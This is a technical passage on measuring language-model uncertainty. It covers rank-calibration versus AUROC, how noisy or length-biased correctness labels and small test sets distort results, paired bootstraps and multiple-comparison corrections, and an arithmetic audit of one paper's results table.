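Rank-calibration can find a stretch of the ranking that runs backwards, which a good AUROC can hide. Suppose two scores sort a large set of answers into five equal groups, from least to most uncertain, and carry no information within a group:

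| | Accuracy of the five groups | AUROC | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 70, 65, 60, 55, 50% | 0.58 | 0 |
| Score B | 95, 90, 30, 60, 25% | 0.78 | 0.10 |

Score B has a much better AUROC, but its fourth group is twice as accurate as its third. A system that kept the least uncertain 60% of answers would keep the third group and set aside the fourth. The kept answers would be 72% accurate, compared with 82% if the two groups were swapped. Huang and colleagues plot the groups' ranks in an "indication diagram", which shows where in the ranking groups are out of order.

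The example also shows why the RCE can't replace the AUROC. Score A has a perfect RCE because accuracy falls steadily as uncertainty rises, but it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Even a constant score has an RCE of zero by definition.

Rank-calibration can also use graded labels directly, whereas AUROC needs a cut-off to separate right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues graded answers to trivia questions by the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0 to 1, based on their overlap with a reference answer. Token probability seemed worse than the other scores they tested when the cut-off was 0.2 or lower, but it had the best AUROC when the cut-off was above 0.8.

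For right-or-wrong labels, rank-calibration is closely related to ordinary calibration. Huang and colleagues prove that if a score is rank-calibrated, some strictly decreasing function turns its uncertainties into calibrated confidences. They also prove that any rank-calibration error (RCE) above zero and up to 0.5 can occur with any expected calibration error (ECE) in the same range, so the size of one error doesn't determine the size of the other.

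Platt scaling can't correct the RCE, because it either leaves the order unchanged or reverses all of it. Isotonic regression sometimes can, because merging groups can remove a reversal, although Huang and colleagues say it can't. For score B, isotonic regression would give the third and fourth groups the same confidence, 0.45, and the RCE would be zero. Huang and colleagues use histogram binning, which can change the order. In one test of GPT-3.5 Turbo on trivia questions, it reduced the RCE of semantic entropy from 0.234 to 0.058.

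### A probability for one answer

A ranking can show that one answer is more likely to be right than another, but not whether it is reliable enough to use. The most confident fifth of a system's answers might be right 99% of the time or 70% of the time, and the AUROC could be the same in both cases.

If confidence is calibrated, a user can decide whether to check an answer by comparing its confidence with a threshold set by the costs, as in the expected-cost rule of the previous section. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a check that always catches the error costs $10, checking is worthwhile only when the confidence is below 0.90. The user can apply this threshold to a single answer without seeing any others.

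The probability applies to all answers with the same score as a group, and the group may include very different cases. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give the example of two equally common kinds of case with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A score of 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated. If these were answers from an AI system, a user who saw only the score would check them all, given the costs above. If the user could also tell the two kinds apart, they would know that an unchecked answer has an expected loss of $10 for one kind and $90 for the other.

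## How do wrong labels and small test sets distort the result?

The measures so far treat every correctness label as true, and they don't account for how much the result depends on which questions were chosen. Label errors usually make a good uncertainty score look worse, but they can also make a useless one look good. A small test set also adds random error.

### How researchers label free text

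In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and counted the labelling methods in them. Some papers used more than one method, and seven did not make theirs clear.

| Method | How it decides whether an answer is right | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | A language model compares the answer with the reference | 39% |
| Text overlap | The two texts share enough words | 28% |
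| Exact or fuzzy match | The texts are the same, or nearly so | 21% |
| Semantic similarity | A neural network rates the texts as close enough in meaning | 16% |
| People | A person reads the answer | 9% |

Only 14 of the 61 papers with automatic labels checked them against human judgments.

Exact-match scoring rejects right answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) checked 150 responses from a test scored this way. All 64 responses marked right were right, but so were 40 of the 62 marked wrong. The other 24 were refusals to answer. The sample was chosen to cover different kinds of case, so these counts don't give an overall error rate. One person did the check by reviewing labels that ChatGPT had proposed.

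Text-overlap methods need a cut-off score for marking an answer correct. ROUGE-L, a common method, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the series is one word long. It covers all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer, and the F1 score, which combines the two shares, is 0.29. A cut-off of 0.3 would therefore mark this correct answer wrong. If the reference is "Battle of Hastings", the wrong answer "Battle of Bosworth" scores 0.67 and would be marked correct even with a cut-off of 0.5.

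Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used code for BLEU, another overlap score, returns zero if either the answer or the reference answer has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in their question sets had one or two words, so even an answer that matched one of these exactly would get zero.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared automatic labels with human ones on 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, each checked by four people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

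| Labelling method | Kappa with the four people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Model judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.5 | 0 |

The model had to answer in a complete sentence, so its answers were much longer than the references, as in the Paris example. A cut-off of 0.5, which several earlier papers had used, gave nearly all the answers the same label.

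People make mistakes too. In the study by Ilia and Aziz, two people agreed with a kappa of 0.88 on one set of factual questions but only 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when human labels contain errors, a judge's measured error rate is its rate of disagreement with a person, not its rate of wrong verdicts. The paper gives a correction, but it requires known human error rates and assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the person's, both among answers that are really right and among those that are really wrong.

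### Choosing a favourable labelling method

Different labels can change which uncertainty score comes out best. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven scores by AUROC on twelve combinations of model and question set, first with human labels and then with automatic ones. The score that was best under human labels had an average rank of 1.7 under the automatic methods that agreed well with people, and 4.4 under those that agreed poorly. A random order would give an average rank of 4.

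A researcher could exploit this. Ielanskyi and colleagues took 14 uncertainty scores and searched for the labelling method and settings that made each look best. They then counted how often each score ranked in the top three on question-answering tests and compared that with a reference that averaged over many model judges.

| Uncertainty score | Top-three share, reference | Top-three share, most favourable labels |
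|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (token probabilities averaged over length) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |

The search shows how much the choice of labels can change the result. A researcher who tries a few labeling methods and keeps the one that gives sensible-looking results could get part of the same gain, though the search isn't evidence that anyone has picked labels this way on purpose.

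Their remedy is to compute the AUROC separately with each of several judges and average the results. The judges differ in model, prompt and random sampling. With one judge, the standard deviation of the result was as high as 0.04, about as large as many of the differences between uncertainty scores. Averaging over four judges halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The halving follows from how they measured it, because averaging four independent draws always halves the standard deviation. Averaging evens out differences between judges but doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

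Labels also change the accuracy, which affects every measure except AUROC even if the ranking is equally good. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) labelled answers to the same 790 questions by two methods. Word overlap marked 25.9% of the answers right, and a small model judge marked 54.6% right. The AUROC of one uncertainty score changed little, from 0.571 to 0.599, and the 95% intervals overlapped. But the highest possible acc@80 is 32% with the word-overlap labels and 68% with the judge's labels.

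### Random label errors

Suppose a labelling method flips each label with probability f, whatever the answer and its uncertainty. Ielanskyi and colleagues give this formula for the effect:

measured AUROC = (1 − 2f) × AUROC + f.

Flipping 5% of labels lowers an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.80. The formula is correct only when half the answers are right. The main text doesn't state this condition, but the derivation in the appendix relies on it as a "class balance assumption". *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with exact labels, reaches an equivalent result and states the condition explicitly.

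The general form needs two quantities: a, the share of "right" labels that are true, and b, the share of "wrong" labels that are true. Draw one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong. There are three cases:

- Both labels are true, with probability ab. The answer labelled right then has the lower uncertainty with probability AUROC.
- Both labels are false, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The pair is the wrong way round, so the probability is 1 − AUROC.
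- One label is false. Both answers are then really right or both really wrong, and the probability is ½.

Santilli and colleagues derive the sum of these cases, which simplifies to

measured AUROC − ½ = (a + b − 1) × (AUROC − ½).

For random flips, let p be the true full-coverage accuracy. The share of answers labelled right is p′ = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, and

a + b − 1 = (1 − 2f) × p(1 − p) / (p′(1 − p′)).

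At 50% accuracy, p′ equals p, so the fraction drops out and the formula reduces to the first one. At any other accuracy, wrong labels distort the result more. The table shows the effect of flipping 5% of labels at random.

| Full-coverage accuracy | Share of "wrong" labels that are false | Measured AUROC when the true value is 0.83 | Measured AUROC of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
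| 80% | 17% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 32% | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.75 |

At 90% accuracy, 1,000 answers include 900 right ones and 100 wrong ones. If 5% of the labels in each group are flipped, 45 right answers are labelled wrong and 5 wrong answers are labelled right. The test then has 140 answers labelled wrong, but nearly a third of them are right, and a good uncertainty score should not tend to rank those as less reliable than other right answers.

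Label errors shrink the Spearman correlation less than they shrink the AUROC's margin over 0.5. At 90% accuracy, the correlation falls by 22% and the margin by 33%. Correct answers mislabeled as wrong bring the measured accuracy closer to 50%, which raises the correlation's maximum possible value and partly offsets the loss.

Random label flips affect every uncertainty score on the same answers by the same factor. On average, they leave the order of the scores unchanged but narrow the gaps between them, so it takes a larger test set to tell two scores apart.

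### Errors that depend on the answer's length

Label errors distort the result more when they are related to the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues studied errors related to answer length. Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers high uncertainty, and ROUGE-L's F1 score tends to mark long answers wrong. Length therefore makes the score and the labels agree, whether or not the answers are correct.

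Suppose half of a system's answers are short and half are long, and 80% of each kind are correct. An uncertainty score that is "low" for short answers and "high" for long ones is useless, with an AUROC of 0.50 and a correlation of zero. If the labelling method marks half of the correct long answers wrong, 80% of the short answers are labelled correct but only 40% of the long ones. The measured AUROC then rises to 0.71 and the size of the Spearman correlation to 0.41.

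Santilli and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested seven labelling methods on four models and four question sets. Answer length did about as well as real uncertainty scores under text-overlap and semantic-similarity labels, but it came last when model judges supplied the labels. They therefore recommend model judges, after checking them against human labels on the task in question.

Length is only one possible link. If the same language model produces the uncertainty score and judges the answers, it may be confident in a wrong answer and also mark it correct, which would make the score look better than it is. A judge that tended to wrongly reject the answers with the lowest uncertainty would have the opposite effect.

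Questions with several valid answers could also link wrong labels to low confidence. Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B questions with one to six right answers, all of them in the reference list. Accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one right answer to 61.7% on those with six, while average confidence, measured by agreement among samples, fell from 51.3% to 35.9% because the samples were spread over more right answers. If the reference list had contained only one answer per question, many of those low-confidence right answers would have been labeled wrong, making the agreement score look better than it was.

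### Mistakes among the most confident answers

A false label usually distorts the result most when it falls on one of the least uncertain answers. If a grader marks answer 1 of the ten as wrong when it is correct, the AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.64, acc@50 falls from 80% to 60%, and the AURC rises from 0.189 to 0.481. The same mistake on answer 8 leaves acc@50 unchanged and raises the AUROC to 0.92, because answer 8 is among the most uncertain.

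False "wrong" labels most easily outnumber real errors among confident answers. If the true selective risk is r and the grader flips a share f of labels at random, the measured risk is r + f(1 − 2r) on average. With 2% of labels flipped, a risk of 30% rises only to 30.8%, but a risk of 1% rises to about 3%, so about two thirds of the apparent errors are right answers. Even an uncertainty score that ranked the answers perfectly could not bring the measured risk below 2% on average in such a test.

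The four confident errors that reversed Traub and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 involved ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. Researchers can recheck the few confident answers labelled wrong with little effort. If they correct only those, the result will be too favourable, because confident answers mistakenly labelled right will remain uncorrected. They also need to recheck a sample of the confident answers labelled right.

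Wrong labels are less of a problem in tasks that a program can grade. *Pinocchio* (2026) used 20 benchmarks, 15 of which needed no model judge. A later check found doubtful grading in only 18 of 12,972 labels.

### The error from a small test

Even with perfect labels, a selective accuracy is an estimate. If q is the selective accuracy, c the coverage and N the number of questions, its standard error is about

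√(q(1 − q) / (cN)).

With 100 questions, 50% coverage and a selective accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.16/50), or 5.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 69% to 91%. The sample size for this estimate is cN, the number of answers kept, so lower coverage makes the estimate less certain.

The formula assumes a fixed cut-off, but the uncertainty at the 50% mark would vary slightly from sample to sample. If the answers near the cut-off are right half the time, allowing for this variation raises the standard error to 6.4 points.

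The normal interval also fails near 100%, where it can include values above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this. In Kaliaperumal's test on maths problems, 47 of 50 answers were right, which gives a Wilson interval of 84% to 98%.

A Spearman correlation has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 1) when the true correlation is zero. With 100 answers that is 0.10, so a measured correlation of 0.2 is barely distinguishable from zero. The standard error is smaller for strong correlations, about 0.07 when the correlation is 0.57 and accuracy is 60%.

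Ten answers are very little evidence of whether a score works. Six right and four wrong answers can be ordered in 210 ways, and 12 of those give an AUROC of 0.83 or more. A score unrelated to correctness would therefore do at least as well as the one in the worked example about 6% of the time.

The AUROC estimate is also noisier when there are few correct or few wrong answers. If a model is 95% accurate, 100 answers include about five wrong ones, and the rank of each wrong answer determines a fifth of the AUROC.

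### When none of the kept answers is wrong

If every kept answer is right, the standard-error formula gives zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate is certain. It is better to calculate an upper limit for the true error rate. If the true error rate is r, the probability of seeing no errors in m independent answers is (1 − r)^m. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So zero errors in m answers shows only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/m.

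To support a claim of "under 1% errors", a test needs about 300 kept answers with no mistakes, which takes about 600 questions at 50% coverage. If one kept answer is wrong, the test needs about 950 questions. The labels must also be very accurate, because a grader that wrongly rejects 1% of right answers would produce about three apparent errors among 300.

Strict cut-offs often keep far fewer answers. In the test by Terven and colleagues, a filter at one confidence threshold kept only two of the answers to 2,000 trivia questions. Both were right, so the selective risk was 0%, but two right answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 78%. (This figure comes from the exact formula because the 3/m rule is too rough for so few answers.) On another set of 500 questions, the same filter kept one answer, which was wrong, so the selective risk was 100%.

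### Answers that are not independent

All these formulas assume independent answers. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) tested uncertainty scores on 4,759 claims from GPT-4o's biographies of only 50 people. If a model mistakes a politician for a racing driver, many claims about that person will be wrong for the same reason.

With about 95 claims per person, even a correlation of 0.1 between the labels of claims about the same person would make the standard error of the accuracy 3.2 times as large. The 4,759 claims would then estimate accuracy about as precisely as 460 independent claims. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard errors that account for this grouping. *evalci* (2026) describes software for computing them and cites cases where they were more than three times as large as the usual standard errors.

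### Comparing two uncertainty scores

Two scores computed on the same answers share the same questions and labels. If the sample happens to contain unusually hard questions, both scores may be lower. A comparison should therefore use the difference between them, which cancels some of this shared error.

The paired bootstrap does this by resampling. A program draws N questions at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the AUROC of both scores on this sample and records the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The same procedure works for acc@c or the Spearman correlation. If questions come in groups, the program should draw whole groups.

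Suppose two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.04, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of their difference is then 0.025, but treating them as independent would give 0.057.

Some bootstrap samples contain only right or only wrong answers, which leaves the AUROC undefined. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) discards these samples. Other papers use alternatives to the bootstrap. *Pinocchio* uses DeLong's test, which calculates the error of a difference between AUROCs from a formula. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) uses permutation tests, which randomly swap the two methods' results on individual questions.

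### Many comparisons at once

Papers often compare several scores on several models and datasets. If 20 independent comparisons involve no real differences, there is still a 64% chance that at least one reaches the usual 5% significance level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict. It uses each comparison's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05.

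*The First Token Knows* (2026) compared a confidence score based on an answer's first token with three alternatives, on six combinations of model and dataset. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, the paired bootstrap gave a p-value below 0.05. The paper did not correct for the number of comparisons. With Holm's correction, nine would remain statistically significant.

In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) used the paired bootstrap and Holm's correction on 836 questions about tables. With the older model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AUROC was 0.756 for stated confidence (95% interval 0.725 to 0.787) and 0.814 for agreement among five samples (0.783 to 0.843). These intervals overlapped slightly, but the paired test between the best self-assessed score and the best score from repeated answers gave a corrected p-value below 0.001 for each of the four models tested.

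The correction doesn't account for Voss choosing the best score of each kind after seeing the results, which favours large gaps. It also doesn't account for the methods producing different answers in some cases. With Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy was 33.0% for the answers with stated confidence and 42.5% for the most common of five samples, so the AUROCs were calculated on different sets of right and wrong answers.

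Correcting for multiple comparisons can also leave a test unable to detect any difference. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) compared four confidence methods on six datasets, using one result per dataset. With six pairs of results, the smallest p-value its test can give is 0.031. Four methods make six pairwise comparisons, so Holm's method multiplied the smallest p-value by six, to 0.19. No difference could have been statistically significant, even if one method had been far better on every dataset.

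Terven and colleagues planned five comparisons before looking at the test results and used a 99% interval for each, the Bonferroni correction for five comparisons. They added points for right answers and subtracted points for wrong ones. A model trained to select which answers to show scored 0.018 points more per trivia question than a filter based on the original model's own confidence, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.026. The intervals for three comparisons of other training methods included zero.

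Resampling questions can't reveal biased labels, because every sample contains the same mistakes. Terven and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after correcting the labels they had checked by hand. The result on trivia questions hardly changed. On the second set of 500 questions, the 99% interval for the selector's advantage was 0.002 to 0.035 before the corrections and included zero afterward.

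## How should a published table of these numbers be read?

Shi and colleagues' 2026 paper on SAGE, a method that trains small language models to state how uncertain they are, reports most of these measures in one table: Brier score, ECE, Spearman correlation, and accuracy at "@80", "@60" and "@50". The table omits full-coverage accuracy, but the other columns limit the values it could take.

### What SAGE does

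To build SAGE's training target, the researchers asked a model each question 20 times and compared every pair of responses. Two responses count as similar if their texts are close in meaning, but as less similar if their final answers differ. An entropy formula turns these similarities into a target uncertainty, which is 0 if all the responses are alike and 1 if they are all unrelated. Training rewards the model for stating an uncertainty close to this target. The reward applies only to the words that state the uncertainty, and the target doesn't depend on which answer is right.

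The main experiments used the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Shi and colleagues give more weight to ranking and selective accuracy than to ECE and the Brier score, because people decide one answer at a time whether to trust it, verify it or abstain. The constant scores described earlier support their argument, since they were perfectly calibrated but useless for making those decisions.

In each column, the table compares SAGE with the best result from five outside methods, which prompt the model for its confidence, adjust that confidence afterwards or train the model in other ways. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and MATH-500 has competition maths problems.

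| Questions | Method | Brier | ECE | Spearman | @80 | @60 | @50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | SAGE | 0.037 | 0.113 | 0.572 | 0.412 | 0.512 | 0.570 |
| | Best outside method | 0.045 | 0.120 | 0.299 | 0.403 | 0.438 | 0.460 |
| MATH-500 | SAGE | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.463 | 0.613 | 0.717 | 0.740 |
| | Best outside method | 0.064 | 0.143 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.700 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA | SAGE | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.617 | 0.506 | 0.583 | 0.650 |
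| | Best outside method | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.523 | 0.494 | 0.517 | 0.570 |

SAGE leads in every column on MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA. On MATH-500 it has by far the best Brier score and ECE, but it ranks the answers only about as well as the best outside method. The five checks below use arithmetic on the published figures.

### Coverage or confidence threshold?

The paper's appendix defines @80 as the accuracy of answers with a confidence above 0.8. The numbers instead fit 80% coverage, meaning accuracy on the most confident 80% of answers. The MATH-500 test has 100 questions, and every @80 value for it matches a whole number of right answers out of 80. SAGE's 0.613, for example, is 49/80 rounded. The @60 and @50 values match whole numbers of right answers out of 60 and 50. A confidence threshold would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, because it would usually keep a different number of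 answers for each method.

SAGE's accuracy also rises from @80 to @50 on all three sets of questions, as it should with a useful score if the numbers after the @ are coverage levels. If they were confidence thresholds, 0.8 would be the strictest of the three, and accuracy should be highest there.

### Three accuracies from a constant score

SAGE has a setting, c, that controls how similar it considers two responses with different final answers. The main experiments use 0.8. With c set to 0, training on MATH-500 went wrong and the model's average stated uncertainty was 0.000. The paper gives no Spearman correlation for this run, which would be undefined if every score was the same. It does give accuracies of 0.562, 0.567 and 0.600, or 45 out of 80, 34 out of 60 and 30 out of 50.

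With every score tied, the software must have sorted the answers by something else, probably their order in the file, and the rise from 56% to 60% is an accident of that order. (If @80 were a confidence threshold, every answer would pass all three thresholds, and the three accuracies would be equal.)

Ties could also affect other rows if the model gave only a few distinct values. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) tested a model whose stated confidence took only four values. The study broke ties at random and averaged over 200 random orders so that the order of the images could not affect the result.

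### Better ranking or better answers?

Shi and colleagues also ran the same training with other targets, including kernel language entropy, which compares the meaning of the responses without checking whether their final answers match. On MMLU-Pro, training with this target gave an @80 of 0.163, compared with 0.412 for SAGE. They attribute SAGE's advantage over the other targets to better identification of reliable answers.

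An acc@80 of 0.163 means that between 13% and 33% of all answers are right, and an acc@80 of 0.412 means that between 33% and 53% are. The two models can therefore have the same full-coverage accuracy only if it is 33% for both. The model trained on kernel language entropy would then have been right on all of the most uncertain fifth of its answers and on only 16% of the rest. Its ranking would be almost reversed, with a Spearman correlation of about −0.47. But its reported correlation is −0.010, and its accuracy is between 16% and 18% at all three coverages, so its full-coverage accuracy was probably about 17%.

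SAGE's share of right answers was at least 33%. So at least about 16 of the 25 points between the two @80 values come from a higher share of right answers rather than better ranking.

Training may have changed the answers as well as the stated uncertainty. The two rows may also come from different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the accuracies for the alternative targets are consistent with a test of 100 questions, while those for SAGE and the outside methods are consistent with 400, and the appendix gives the number as 800. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's stated reason for not reporting full-coverage accuracy, which is that all methods were evaluated on the same pool of sampled answers.

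### How many answers make up the gain?

For the 1.5B model on MATH-500, SAGE raised @50 from 0.660 with plain prompting to 0.740, which means 37 of 50 answers were right instead of 33. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −10 to +26 percentage points. A paired comparison might narrow it, but the paper reports no intervals. For the 7B model, @80 fell slightly, from 47 right answers to 45.

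On TriviaQA, the gain over the best outside method @50 is also 0.08. This gain is calculated from 200 answers, and its interval still narrowly includes zero.

The Spearman result on MMLU-Pro is much stronger, and is the best evidence in the table that the training improved the ranking. With 400 questions, the gap between 0.572 and 0.299 is nearly four standard errors. A difference in accuracy can't explain it either. The @80 values limit how far apart the two accuracies can be, and within those limits a higher ceiling on the correlation could raise it by only about a fifth, unless ties matter, while SAGE nearly doubled it.

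### A Brier score against what?

SAGE's Brier score on MATH-500 is 0.020, which the accuracies in the same row make impossible if each answer is labeled simply right or wrong. An @50 of 0.740 means 37 of the 50 most confident answers were right and 13 were wrong. The top 80 included 49 right answers, so another 12 ranked from 51st to 80th.

Let t be the confidence of the fiftieth answer. The 13 errors have a confidence of at least t, so each adds at least t² to the total squared error. The 12 right answers have a confidence of at most t, so each adds at least (1 − t)². The sum

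13t² + 12(1 − t)²

is smallest at t = 0.48, where it is 6.24. Even if the other 75 answers add nothing, the Brier score over 100 answers is at least 0.062, three times the reported value.

The run with constant scores shows the same thing more simply. Its confidence was always 1, so its Brier score against correctness would equal its error rate, which was at least 0.35, but the paper reports a score of 0.083.

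Shi and colleagues apparently compared the stated uncertainty with the training target instead, which comes from the model's own repeated responses. The paper describes the Brier score and ECE as measures of "empirical reliability", but its appendix says the evaluation tests how well stated uncertainty matches the target. The ECE values fit the appendix. These are four of the eleven settings of c on MATH-500:

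| c | Average target | Average stated uncertainty | Difference | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.000 | 0.193 | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.164 | 0.111 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.377 | 0.347 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.470 | 0.497 | 0.027 | 0.035 |

In all eleven runs, the ECE is within 0.016 of the difference between the two averages. Each run also seems to be scored against its own target. At c = 1, SAGE becomes kernel language entropy. Their Brier scores, 0.0202 for SAGE and 0.0205 for kernel language entropy, measure distance from different targets, so comparing them can't show which model is better calibrated.

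A Brier score of 0.020 is also less impressive against this target than it would be against correctness, because the target varies little between questions. Its standard deviation is 0.162 at c = 0.8, so a model that always output the average target would score about 0.162², or 0.026.

The target itself is uncertain because the published averages conflict with the published formula. Under the formula, a higher c makes responses with different answers count as more alike, which can't raise the entropy, but the average target rises with c, from 0.19 to 0.47.

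The figures also don't support the paper's claim of reduced overconfidence on MATH-500. Before training, the 1.5B model's average stated uncertainty was 0.526 away from the average target of about 0.38. Uncertainty can't be negative, so the average must have been above the target, at about 0.90, which is a confidence of about 0.10. The model got at least 45% of the questions right, so it was strongly underconfident, unless someone mixed up confidence and uncertainty when converting the scores.

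### Agreement is not correctness

Matching a model's stated uncertainty to its own behaviour is a reasonable goal. Liu and Cohan call this "faithful calibration" and distinguish it from calibration against correctness. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, defend it as an aim in itself. They define "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They argue that a model can learn this from its internal state, but may lack the information to tell all its errors from its correct answers. They accept that some confident errors would remain and say only more knowledge can remove them.

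Shi and colleagues warn that a model can be stable but wrong. How often this happens depends on the model and the questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 models. Each run included 50 samples per question. The Spearman correlation between agreement among the samples and the correctness of the most common answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

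The largest of these models, GPT-4.1, did worst on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Treating agreement as confidence gave a Brier score of 0.42 against correctness. A model that stated its agreement rate exactly as its confidence would score 0 against agreement, so the choice of reference could change the result from 0.42 to 0.

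Ding found a similar problem in a small test of newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. A few of the questions may have faulty reference answers, which would inflate this error rate.

Larger models don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in every sample. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed just as common or became more common.

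Reasoning before answering can also make errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. On MATH-500, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32B model. It rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so there were fewer errors, but those that remained were harder to detect by checking whether answers agreed.

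Agreement can help rank answers by correctness, and SAGE's Spearman correlation on MMLU-Pro suggests that a model can learn this ranking from agreement alone. A reader who wants to know how often answers with 90% stated confidence are right needs a Brier score or ECE measured against correctness, and SAGE's table includes neither.

The reference also affects the comparison with other methods. LoVeC, one of the outside methods, trains models to match their confidence to factual correctness (*LoVeC*, 2025). If the Brier score in SAGE's table measures distance from the model's own agreement, it penalises LoVeC for being trained toward a different target.

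### What such a table should report

Basic figures such as accuracy and the number of questions let readers find mistakes. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a reproduction of an earlier paper, used them to question that paper's "best possible" AURC of 0.068. A perfect ranking of the earlier paper's 300 problems, at 63% accuracy and over the stated range of coverages, would have scored about 0.01.

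A table of these measures should give:

- **The reference for each column.** This is either correctness, with the grading rule, or the model's own agreement. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, add that the score and the label must refer to the same answer.
- **Full-coverage accuracy and the number of test questions for every row.** *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports selective accuracy as a gain over full-coverage accuracy.
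- **The meaning of "@80".** If it is a confidence threshold, the table also needs the coverage that results.
- **The number of distinct scores and the treatment of ties.** *ShiftGuard* (2026) handles ties in the AURC by averaging, as Herzog and colleagues do.
- **A ranking measure that doesn't depend on accuracy, such as AUROC, beside the Spearman correlation and ECE.**
- **The full prompt.** Kim and Kang kept the answers and labels fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probabilities. The average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757.
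- **An interval for the difference between methods, computed on the same questions.**
- **The whole curve where space allows.** Yona and colleagues recommend this because a single cut-off can hide how many right answers a system must give up to reach a low error rate.

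## What have these measures shown about language models?

In 2025, Tao and colleagues tested 80 language models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all now old. Each model gave a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with hedged wording where its answer was uncertain. The researchers took three uncertainty scores from each response, based on its token probabilities, its stated confidence and a second model's rating of its hedging.

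Good calibration did not ensure good ranking. For hedging words, the rank correlation between the models' ECE and AUROC was close to zero. These three models show how far the two can diverge:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, hedging words | AUROC, hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91.5% | 0.064 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 88.0% | 0.015 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 63.5% | 0.252 | 0.781 |

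An accurate model such as Phi-4-reasoning can get a low ECE by expressing high confidence in every answer, like the constant scores described earlier. GPT-4.1 nano was badly overconfident, but its confidence scores were the best of the three models' at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

Phi-4-reasoning's measured accuracy may be too high. The model has 14 billion parameters, yet it outscored the far larger DeepSeek-R1 (84.6%). Tao and colleagues dropped responses from which a program could not extract an answer or a confidence, 17% on average. Reasoning models often ran out of space before answering, probably most often on hard questions, so dropping those responses would raise measured accuracy.

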